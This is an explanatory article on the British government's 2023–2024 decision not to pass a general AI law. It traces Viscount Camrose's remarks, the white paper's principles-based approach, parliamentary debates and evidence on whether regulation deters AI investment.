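# Viscount Camrose's 2023 statement that Britain would not legislate on AI soon

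## What did Viscount Camrose say, and what did "in the short term" mean?

On 16 November 2023 Viscount Camrose, the United Kingdom's first minister for artificial intelligence (AI), told a Financial Times conference that there would be no British law on AI "in the short term" because early regulation could hold back innovation. This was the policy of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which wanted existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, to handle AI with the powers they already had. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 Parliament had passed no general law on AI.

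### The remarks of 16 November

The date and host fit the Financial Times's Future of AI Summit, which was held at 155 Bishopsgate, London, on 15 and 16 November, according to OpenUK's *Future of AI Summit 2023*. Slashdot's *UK Will Refrain From Regulating AI 'in the Short Term'* quotes a long passage of the newspaper's report. In the key sentence, only "in the short term" is in Camrose's own words. The newspaper wrote the rest, including the government's worry that heavy-handed rules could curb the industry's growth. It is therefore unclear whether Camrose was ruling out only a bill devoted to AI or any new statutory rule that affected it.

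"I would never criticise any other nation's act on this," Camrose said. "But there is always a risk of premature regulation." He argued that a government that rushes is "not actually making anybody as safe as it sounds" and is meanwhile "stifling innovation". He was claiming that a hasty law protects people less than its supporters say, not that it protects nobody.

Trade press coverage lost some of this within a day. UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the ‘short term’* reported that Camrose argued rushed regulation could fail to make the technology any safer, which is a stronger claim than the quotation supports. It also reported that he disapproved of China's rules in particular, but the quotation it gives as support does not mention China, and in it he declines to criticise any country.

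UKTN also wrongly reported that the EU had already passed its AI Act. The Financial Times mistakenly expected the Act to come into force before the end of 2023. In February 2024, *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, still described an EU that "inches closer to approving" it. The Act came into force that August. UKTN's mistake matters a little because it made Britain look like the last to move when the most ambitious of the foreign laws was still a draft.

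Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, two weeks before the conference (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). There, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration on the safe development of powerful AI, and the participants agreed that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, which directs the US government but is not an act of Congress, and China was already putting rules into effect. Sunak had warned in an October speech that AI could help terrorists build chemical and biological weapons, and that in the worst case people could lose control of it altogether. He nonetheless said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". An MP later quoted that line against ministers in a Commons exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament,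 a website that republishes the official record of debates.

### Camrose's office, and what a remark from it was worth

Viscount Camrose, Jonathan Berry, was a Conservative hereditary peer who had sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, since 2022. The UK government's *Viscount Camrose* profile lists him as Parliamentary Under Secretary of State in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. A Parliamentary Under Secretary holds the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. Rembold's *Regulating AI in the UK*, a profile for the American university where Camrose took a business degree, describes a career of more than 20 years in organisational change and the adoption of technology, at companies including Pfizer, BP and Shell. It also says he led the department, but Michelle Donelan did, as Secretary of State.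 According to IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, he supported the government's AI programme in the Lords and was also responsible for intellectual property, cyber security, the national mapping agency and all of the department's other business in that House. No AI minister sat in the cabinet until July 2026, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

A junior minister's remark at a conference has no legal force, and the cabinet can change the policy the next day. But ministers by convention speak for the whole government, so the remark is decent evidence of the policy that day. Better evidence is the government's formal reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises DSIT. The reply was published at 11:00 on the same Thursday, according to the record of the committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The law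 firm Bristows' summary (*AI Governance Update*) lists among its main points that the government would not immediately introduce AI-specific legislation, so Camrose was repeating a settled position to a business audience.

Camrose's superior, Donelan, had sounded friendlier to regulation in Washington three days earlier. She described her "mantra" as "regulate to innovate" and said regulation need not stifle innovation, because businesses want to know the rules before they invest. The transcript, Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), shows that she had in mind a set of common principles for existing regulators, whereas Camrose was talking about a new statute. The two positions are compatible, though the speeches gave rather different impressions of the government's attitude.

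### How a British law is made

A government can set out policy without Parliament by publishing a white paper, as the Sunak government had done for AI in March 2023. White papers often come before a proposed law, but they have no legal force. Ministers normally need an Act of Parliament, or powers from an earlier Act, to create duties that courts will enforce.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told the news site PoliticsHome that passing an AI law would take a year or longer. The monarch announces the government's main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. A bill must then pass both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. Each House gives it a formal first reading, debates its general principles at second reading, examines the text line by line in committee, and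 considers it again at report stage and third reading. Once the two Houses agree on the wording, the monarch gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act, although ministers often bring parts of it into force later.

That timetable explains much of what "in the short term" meant in practice. In August 2023 the Commons committee had asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the coming session. The King's Speech of 7 November did not include one, and the committee complained the next day in a statement carried by Wired-GOV's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). The opposition pointed out that ministers had included a bill on London's pedicabs. A general election was due by January 2025 at the latest. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports the committee's reasoning that a government which missed this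 session could not get an AI law passed until the end of 2025. Greg Clark, a Conservative former business secretary, also thought a law was now unlikely before the election, according to a Commons exchange reported in Inverness Courier's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*.

The government had picked its bills for the year nine days before Camrose spoke. It could still have added one, as Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, said in the Lords on 14 November when he asked Camrose to commit to doing so (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Camrose did not commit to this. An individual member of either House can also bring a private member's bill, and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, did so on 22 November. SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) explains that his bill would have set up a new AI Authority. Few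 such bills become law without the government's help.

### Camrose's other statements, October to December 2023

Three weeks before the conference, Camrose had said that AI regulation must move faster than the Online Safety Bill, which regulates harmful material on the internet and had just become law after, by his count, six years. "We cannot do that," he said in an interview for PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*, because the technology would have moved on. He wanted "very, very targeted regulation" that fixed problems as they arose, but he first wanted "measurable, observable evidence" of a problem, not just a worry that something might happen. He also compared public fear of AI with the earlier fear of genetically modified crops. Read alongside this interview, the November remark is about when to start legislating. Camrose wanted to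 wait for evidence and then legislate narrowly and fast.

Camrose came closest to stating a formal condition for legislation in the Lords on 14 November. He told the House that the government had "not ruled out legislative action" and would turn to it when there was evidence of substantial risks against which "non-statutory measures would be ineffective". Such measures include guidance and voluntary agreements with companies. A serious risk would therefore not justify a law if a voluntary agreement could deal with it. When Lord Bassam pressed him, Camrose answered that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and objected only to laws written before anyone fully understood the technology. He pointed to Bengio's report as a source of that understanding. He also rejected the idea that AI in Britain was unregulated, since data protection, competition, equality and human rights law all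 applied to it.

He went further on 28 November, before a Lords committee studying large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), is a better guide to his meaning than the conference quotations because he was answering follow-up questions with two officials beside him. He said that the knowledge needed for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, did not yet exist anywhere in the world. "There is no set timeline for when we will do it," he told the committee, but he suspected that there would "inevitably come a point when binding requirements" fell on both regulators and companies.

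This was not a promise of an AI bill. In the same answer, Camrose said that action might take the form of new legislation, amendments to existing laws, or measures with no statutory force. A modest amendment obliging regulators to follow the government's principles would have counted as a binding requirement. He also said the choice between regulation, safety and innovation might be a "false dichotomy", which fits poorly with his remarks to the conference twelve days earlier about rushed rules stifling innovation.

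The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule. If it was not, he said, the refusal would itself be "a piece of evidence" for regulating, and the government would need to "move quickly". This was the most concrete trigger for regulation that he gave, but it was hypothetical, since the largest AI companies had by then voluntarily agreed to hand over their models for safety testing.

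Copyright was a more immediate test of this position. AI developers and the owners of books, music and pictures were negotiating a voluntary code on the use of copyrighted work to train models. Camrose told the committee that if the talks failed, the government would have to look at other means, possibly including legislation, though he very much hoped to avoid it. Lewis Silkin reported that the government's Intellectual Property Office had abandoned the code by early February 2024. The government then said it would seek another voluntary measure, working with both sides on ways to make AI training more transparent.

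On 4 December Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, asked what timescale the government thought appropriate for further AI legislation. Camrose answered that regulators already had powers and were using them, and that an update on the government's approach would follow "shortly" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Lord Browne called the policy "masterly inactivity". Camrose replied that Britain was not, as far as he was aware, behind anyone in regulating AI, but he still gave no date. The update, which the government had promised for the end of the year, appeared in February 2024.

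In these statements, Camrose gave a condition for legislating but no date. He also did not say how much risk would count as substantial, or who would decide that voluntary measures had failed. When a peer asked how ministers would set the "tests" they reportedly planned for new AI laws, DSIT replied in writing that it was willing to legislate "if required" but needed to understand the issues first (Parallel Parliament).

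The government came closest to giving a date in December, when Donelan warned against a "lurch to legislate" and, according to Lewis Silkin's *New year, new UK regulatory approach to AI* (2023), the indication was that no AI law would come in the current session of Parliament. With an election due so soon, that meant in practice not until after the election. The February paper kept the condition but gave no date. The government now accepted that every country would eventually need new laws on AI, but only once understanding of the risks "has matured", in the words quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*. Camrose used much the same argument against Lord Holmes's bill, insisting on a "deeper understanding" of the risks before any new law, according to the headline of Jersey Evening Post's *‘Deeper understanding’ of AI risks is needed before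 new laws*.

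## How was AI to be governed without a new law?

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament on 29 March, set out the policy Camrose defended in November. In her foreword, she wrote that ministers did not "initially" intend to legislate, because doing so too early could burden businesses. Regulators would instead apply five principles to AI through the laws they already enforced, and a team in central government would help them do so consistently.

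Much of this came from Boris Johnson's government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes a July 2022 policy paper in which the government asked regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens on companies. ChatGPT came out that November, so the basic design was older than the general-purpose chatbots that later caused it the most difficulty.

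### Principles, regulators and a postponed duty

Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop carries less risk than a similar one that helps diagnose patients, so they saw no reason to treat the two alike. For the same reason, they described AI by two traits instead of giving it a rigid legal definition. AI is adaptive, meaning it infers patterns from data, often ones people cannot see, and autonomous, meaning it can make some decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. Each regulator could then write a definition suited to its own field.

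The five principles are broad:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible should keep checking them for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
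- Accountability and governance: someone should oversee each system, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

The principles were not binding. Regulators would work them into guidance on existing law, and each could decide how much a given principle mattered in its sector. The government added that the approach would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage", even though redress was one of the principles.

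Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with the existing ones. They acknowledged that this left a coordination problem. AI products could fall under several regulators, companies had complained of uncoordinated demands, and government research had found gaps in AI expertise at many regulators. So a central team, at first inside government, would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that no regulator covered, watch for new developments and judge whether the arrangement was working. It would also try to keep British rules compatible with foreign ones and support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market. The team could point out a gap in a regulator's powers, but closing it might still take an Act of Parliament.

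The white paper proposed one new law, a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Ministers expected to introduce it after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but kept the option of dropping it if regulators managed well without it. Regulators would have to be able to show that they had taken the principles into account, but could still conclude that their sectors needed no action. The duty would have applied only to regulators, not companies, so it was much narrower than the AI legislation the EU was debating. It still mattered because some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles.

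### An unfair hiring tool

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), the UK government's reply to the consultation on its white paper, includes an invented case that shows fairly well where the system worked and where it fell short. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The tool runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The foreign company that developed the model trained it on biased records of past hiring. The tool rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job. She gets no satisfactory explanation from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim.

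A job applicant who believes a computer program discriminated against her may be able to use existing law. The Equality Act 2010 can apply to a discriminatory decision whether a manager or a program made it, and an employment tribunal can hear her claim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees that Act. Data protection law separately requires the firm to process her personal data fairly and restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces that law and can issue enforcement notices. The UK government's white paper gives a similar hypothetical example, in which these two regulators join with the inspectorate for employment agencies to publish guidance for recruitment companies. The guidance might cover what to tell candidates, how to check a supplier, how to test for bias and how a candidate could contest the result.

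If a bank's AI tool offered Ms Smith a worse loan because of her race or sex, equality and data protection law would again cover her. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and lenders, also has its own rules on fairness. She might be better protected as a borrower than as a job applicant, since lenders have a dedicated regulator and ordinary employers do not.

But Ms Smith complains because she was obviously qualified and suspects something is wrong, and the tool's bias comes to light only once someone investigates. A candidate with a middling application would probably have put the rejection down to the competition. Most people who answered the consultation question on redress thought the existing routes inadequate, because AI harms are hard to spot and going to court is expensive. Some wanted an AI ombudsman to take up complaints across all sectors. The transparency principle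 would encourage, but not oblige, the firm to tell candidates about the tool.

The claim is also brought against the wrong company. The UK government explained that the law often holds the last business in the chain liable, here the accountancy firm, and only in limited circumstances the software company that supplied it. Equality law is difficult to apply to anyone further back in the chain. The foreign developer whose training data caused the problem may therefore face no legal consequence, while the accountancy firm pays for a fault it could not have fixed. The government worried that this would harm applicants and deter businesses from buying AI, but it had already judged in the white paper that it was too soon to change who was liable.

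The same foundation model might be used in several fields, including in hospital software. Each regulator could pursue organisations that used the model in its field, but none was responsible for the model itself. The government accepted that many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train such models.

### The response of February 2024

The government published its reply on 6 February 2024, drawing on 409 written submissions. Over half of respondents thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them effectively. Most of those who answered on the "due regard" duty favoured it, and around a third wanted further targeted measures in law. Ministers put the duty off again, saying that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" for now and that they would keep the question under review.

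The government announced £10 million for regulators to share to build up their AI skills and tools, and £80 million for nine AI research hubs on the same day. DSIT's own AI staff, by contrast, grew quickly, from about 20 people in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, counting the new AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

Ministers had also written to a number of regulators asking each to publish its plans for AI by 30 April. Each plan was to cover the regulator's steps to apply the principles, the AI risks in its sector, its current skills and its work for the next twelve months. The request was not legally binding, but ministers intended to use the answers to decide whether the duty was necessary. Sunak called the general election on 22 May, about three weeks after the deadline, which left little time to act on the answers.

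On legislation, Camrose's test of the previous November, substantial risks that voluntary measures could not handle, now became a longer list. The government would consider binding rules only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it could not be confident enough that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
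- it had found a targeted measure that would reduce the risks significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

Anyone asking for a law would therefore have had to show both that there was a problem and that a good remedy already existed. Like Camrose, the government did not say how much risk would justify a law.

The UK government made a strong case for binding duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A flaw in one such model could cause harm in several sectors at once, and the businesses using it might be unable to find the flaw. Voluntary promises could also weaken as companies competed to release more capable systems. In March 2023 ministers had called it premature to take specific regulatory action on foundation models, though they had suggested requiring companies to report models above a certain size. By February 2024 they expected every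 country to eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models.

Any such rules would cover only a few companies. The government suggested selecting them by how much computing power they had used to train a model and how the model scored on tests of risky abilities, with thresholds that could change as the technology did. These developers might then have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in a prescribed way, meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and bias. Ministers left the harder questions open, including what new powers regulators would need, whether some abilities should trigger controls on releasing a model openly, and when a developer might have to pause its work. They promised to consult experts over the summer and publish an update by the end of 2024.

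Until then Britain would rely on cooperation. At Donelan's request, seven leading AI companies had published their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The AI Safety Institute had begun testing under voluntary arrangements with developers, but it was not a regulator. If it found a dangerous ability, it would contact the developer about fixing it.

### Were officials drafting a law by April 2024?

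In mid-April the Financial Times reported that officials had started work on legislation for the most powerful models. According to City A.M.'s *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models*, the newspaper's sources were two people briefed on the plans, who expected a law that would make developers share their algorithms with the government and prove that they had tested for safety. It would apply to the underlying models rather than consumer products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported speculation that the law would make the voluntary testing arrangements mandatory.

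The evidence supports the story, within limits. Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) credited the Financial Times with the news but also cited unnamed people of its own, possibly the same sources. It reported that officials were "in the early stages of devising legislation", that no bill was imminent, and that a consultation would probably wait for the AI summit in France, in late 2024 or early 2025. The headline overstates this. On that evidence officials were still working out a policy, and there is no sign that they had written the text of a bill. DSIT did not deny the work, telling City A.M. that it had already set out its initial thinking on binding measures. Sunak's spokesman repeated the February position.

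ITPro's *UK AI regulation* overstated the news by presenting it as a possible backtrack from the light-touch approach, since the February response had already promised more work on these same duties. The leak added some detail on what the duties might be and rough timing, which put even a consultation after the likely date of the election.

Ministers' next step also relied on voluntary commitments. At the Seoul AI summit, which Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI promised to write and follow safety frameworks for their most advanced models, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts.

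### The Automated Vehicles Act

The Sunak government kept to its position until it lost office in July 2024. It introduced no AI bill and never brought the "due regard" duty to Parliament. However, a law on self-driving vehicles received Royal Assent on 20 May.

Camrose must have known about the Automated Vehicles Bill, so he cannot have meant that no new statute would affect AI. Westminster Brief's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* records that the government introduced the bill in the Lords on 8 November 2023, eight days before the Financial Times conference. Its second reading was on 28 November, the day he told a Lords committee that there was no timeline for a law on frontier AI.

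The white paper had used self-driving cars as its example of a gap that regulators could not fill alone. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which is little help when software does the driving. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, published recommendations with its Scottish counterpart in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act follows them, according to the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament* (2024).

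The Act imposes legal duties on companies. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024), a self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver and must pass checks before it goes on the road. While the car drives itself, the person behind the wheel is not responsible for how it drives, but a company such as the manufacturer or software developer can be. Independent investigators will examine incidents. The Act covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, and ministers still had to write detailed rules before companies could make full use of it.

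"No UK law on AI" meant no general law on AI. The stated purpose of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is "to regulate the use of automated vehicles", which matches the white paper's preference for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Two other government bills then before Parliament also affected AI, though neither was specifically about it. One would have let companies make more decisions about people by computer alone, with safeguards, and the other gave the competition regulator more tools in digital markets, including those for AI.

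Self-driving cars were also an easier case than most. Manufacturers wanted the law because they needed to know the rules before they could sell their product, and the British developers Wayve and Oxa both welcomed it. The Act did nothing for a job applicant like Ms Smith, and it did not affect the developers of general-purpose models, whose legal responsibilities were, by the government's own account, the least clear in the industry.

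## Were the reasons for waiting good ones?

Camrose and his colleagues gave four reasons for waiting: AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate; a law written before anyone has observed the harms will address the wrong ones and give false assurance; the cost of complying with new rules puts off investors; and existing regulators already have powers over AI. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and they count against different kinds of law. For example, fast change is a reason to avoid a long, detailed statute, but hardly a reason to avoid a one-page duty on regulators.

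### Can a law keep up with AI?

Camrose told the Lords on 22 March 2024 that legislating too soon could easily produce rules that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)). Few people disputed that AI was developing quickly. In January 2026 Camrose, by then in opposition, said the technology was "moving far faster than anyone has expected", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

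But speed is also a reason to start early, because a government that waits for a problem to become clear and then spends a year or more passing an Act will be regulating old models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in August 2023 that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology, and that foreign rules might become the default even if they were worse than what Britain could write. Ministers also already expected to legislate for the "due regard" duty, and Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* quotes the committee's view that this commitment alone suggested a bill in the next session.

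A law does not have to describe the technology in detail. Health and safety laws have proved "remarkably durable", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Legislators can also write regular reviews into an Act, as Policy Options (2023) suggested for Canada's proposed AI law.

Camrose's best evidence on this point came later, from the EU. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* found that the EU's rules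 were so cumbersome and politically fraught that they were hard to adjust in response to evidence.

The postponement strengthens the case against a long statute written in advance. It does little to weaken the case for a short one, and it does not show that the duties themselves were mistaken. The EU also amended its law within two years of its coming into force, and used the same amendment to ban apps that make fake nude images. The Exeter study was more favourable to American states, which had passed binding laws on particular problems such as deepfakes. Their approach was close to the narrow, reactive regulation Camrose said he wanted, although they used legislation.

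### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes's private member's bill was short, at eight pages, and left most of the detail to ministers. The text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would have required them to:

- create an AI Authority to check that regulators were taking account of AI, look for gaps between them, review existing laws, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors;
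- make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an AI officer, responsible for safe and unbiased use;
- make anyone training AI give the Authority a record of the outside data and copyrighted work involved, with an assurance of informed consent;
- make suppliers label AI products and services, with health warnings, and let customers refuse consent in advance;
- make businesses open their AI systems to accredited auditors.

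The Authority would have had to consider the white paper's five principles, among others. With the approval of both Houses, ministers could have rewritten the principles, changed the Authority's functions or abolished it, all without a new Act. This flexibility is a fairly good answer to the worry about pace, but it would have left ministers to decide most of what the law meant in practice.

The bill had other weaknesses. It required any business that used AI, including a café with a chatbot, to have an AI officer, though Lord Holmes said that a start-up need not hire anyone new for the role. It contained no special safety duties for frontier AI. Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in the government's example, would have learned about the recruitment tool from a label, and an audit might have found the bias, but the bill gave the Authority no role in hearing individual complaints.

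The Lords debated the bill at second reading on 22 March 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), Lord Holmes asked what peers would know in twelve months that they did not know already. Most speakers supported the bill or its aims. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, had searched the white paper for a list of all Britain's regulators and what they regulate, but found none. He wanted to keep the bill's search for gaps even if the rest failed.

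Several other Conservatives had doubts about the Authority. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, could not support the idea. Lord Vaizey thought it was too early for an AI safety regulator, and Lord Ranger did not believe that a single authority could control the technology. Lord Ranger's objection did not quite fit the proposal, because Lord Holmes wanted the Authority to coordinate existing regulators, not replace them.

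Camrose replied that a team inside his department could do the coordinating for now. He thought it too soon to require AI officers, even at the developers of the most capable systems. He also made a good point about labelling, which was that nobody had yet proved the technology at scale. His case against a statutory Authority was weaker, because he also said the government expected to need a statutory duty on regulators eventually. Lord Holmes, closing the debate, recalled Camrose's remark at the Financial Times conference and agreed that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, but argued that regulation of the right size would encourage it.

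At third reading on 10 May, Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, asked Camrose whether there would be a legislative framework at all, and said Britain had lost the momentum of Sunak's early leadership on AI and would slip back quickly. Camrose did not accept this and mentioned the coming Seoul summit, according to Parallel Parliament. He saw "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment" and passing a law on specific risks, "rather than blanket legislation". Mentioning the summit did little to answer Lord Empey's question about a legislative framework.

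The bill then left the Lords, but it fell when Sunak called the election, according to Lewis Silkin. Lord Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, under the Labour government. The official record, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), lists a first reading and no later stage.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

Camrose's comparison with genetically modified (GM) food concerns the second claim, about legislating before the harms are known. He told PoliticsHome that one side had said the public shouldn't worry, and everyone else had refused to believe it. He said this led to an "arguably wrong decision" to limit foods that "turned out to be much safer than everybody thought".

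If he was right about GM food, the example shows that lawmakers can act on a fear that later proves exaggerated, and that people then lose benefits they never see. But Camrose chose the example knowing how it had ended. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave one example on each side. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of a motor car with a red flag, which soon looked silly. Seat belts date from 1885, but drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. Nobody could know in 2023 which case AI would resemble. The GM example also concerns limits on using a product, so it has little bearing on a duty to test one. By Camrose's own account, the trouble began when the public did not trust reassurances, which is a problem for a policy that relied on voluntary promises by companies.

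Some harms from AI were already happening. Copyright owners were complaining that developers had used their work without permission. In *AI Regulation Report*, Holmes (2025) argued for his bill using eight kinds of people affected by AI, including a job seeker, a benefit claimant and a transplant patient. Holmes chose these examples as a campaigner, so they can't show how common the harms are, but they do suggest where a targeted law might have started.

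Camrose's position is harder to defend for rare disasters. The Lords committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. It thought one unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and found no agreed warning signs. Without warning signs, the first "measurable, observable evidence" of such a risk might be the disaster itself. The government replied that the AI Safety Institute would test models and find dangerous abilities beforehand. That is a good reply if developers cooperate, but the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms and called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models.

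The committee therefore agreed with the government only in part. It said that extensive legislation aimed solely at large language models was "not currently appropriate", because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Wider AI law was outside its inquiry. But the committee also wanted mandatory tests, powers for some regulators to investigate and punish companies, and new copyright legislation if necessary. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Baroness Stowell wrote in a letter a few months later that the government's failure to act on copyright was "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". Waiting had favoured developers, who could carry on while copyright owners had to go to court.

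The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, by contrast, moved closer to the government. In its final report of May 2024, it said the sector-by-sector approach was right, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It now wanted legislation if that approach seemed insufficient, and asked ministers to publish their analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers, as Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable* reports.

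### Does regulation drive AI companies away?

Ministers did not think that all regulation was bad for business. Camrose told the Lords committee in November 2023 that regulation was a "necessary precondition to innovation", according to Research Live's *Regulation a ‘precondition’ for AI adoption, AI minister says*. In *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) makes a similar argument about trust, writing that diners do not have to inspect a restaurant's kitchen because someone regulates it. In the March 2024 debate, Viscount Chandos cited a representative of the drug company Merck who said that the life sciences thrive in countries with strong regulation. These are reasons to doubt that regulation always deters investment, but they do not show what a particular AI law would cost.

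The best data on the question come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and the UK with the American one, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Of 68 cases across the two markets, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

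Britain had no AI Act and fewer delays than the EU, which seems to support Camrose, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially on training models with personal data, which is broadly similar in Britain and the EU. GovAI thought the EU had more delays probably because it enforced that law more strictly and was slower to explain how it applied to language models.

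The study strengthens the general claim that regulation can delay products, but it cannot show how many more delays a British AI law would have caused. It does not directly measure investment, or what people gained from having their data protected. Companies' motives are also hard to judge from public sources, particularly since a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product is not ready. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, twice the overall rate, so a company's own products and choices probably matter as well as the law.

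The delays were also less serious than the percentages may make them seem. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the capability index the researchers used, and they found no delayed or withheld public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that EU data protection rules were stalling AI adoption, which went further than the study. The researchers counted releases, not how many people or businesses used AI, and did not blame data protection for all of the 11%.

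Other evidence is thinner. In January 2025 OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in both the EU and Britain, according to Fortune (2025), so the lack of an AI law had not been enough to get it released here. In a poll reported in ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race*, a fifth of British chief executives said they had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty, compared with a third in Germany and four in ten in France. But the poll came from Dataiku, which sells AI software, and it measured the effect of uncertainty about rules, which a clear law might reduce, rather than the cost of following them.

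In the March 2024 debate, Baroness Stowell raised the more specific worry that extensive rules would protect the largest technology companies from competition. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a start-up can. This is a decent argument for limiting duties to the biggest developers, as the government was considering, but not for having no duties.

### Did regulators have what they needed?

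Camrose told the Lords in March 2024 that regulators could act on AI "now", and he was right that many laws already applied to it. But regulators also needed the staff to use their powers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked ten regulators about their specialists. The Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists, and the Information Commissioner's Office had nine people working on AI governance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees the law that Ms Smith would rely on, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. It wanted to hire data scientists but had little money for them. When the committee questioned regulators in November 2023, eight months after the white paper, they did not seem to know what was happening with the central teams meant to help them.

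More money could fix a staff shortage without a new law, but not the problems that the Joint Committee on Human Rights described in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The cross-party committee of MPs and peers had taken evidence for over a year. It found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them, so some people harmed by AI could not get redress. Often they did not know an organisation had used AI on them. The committee heard of systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

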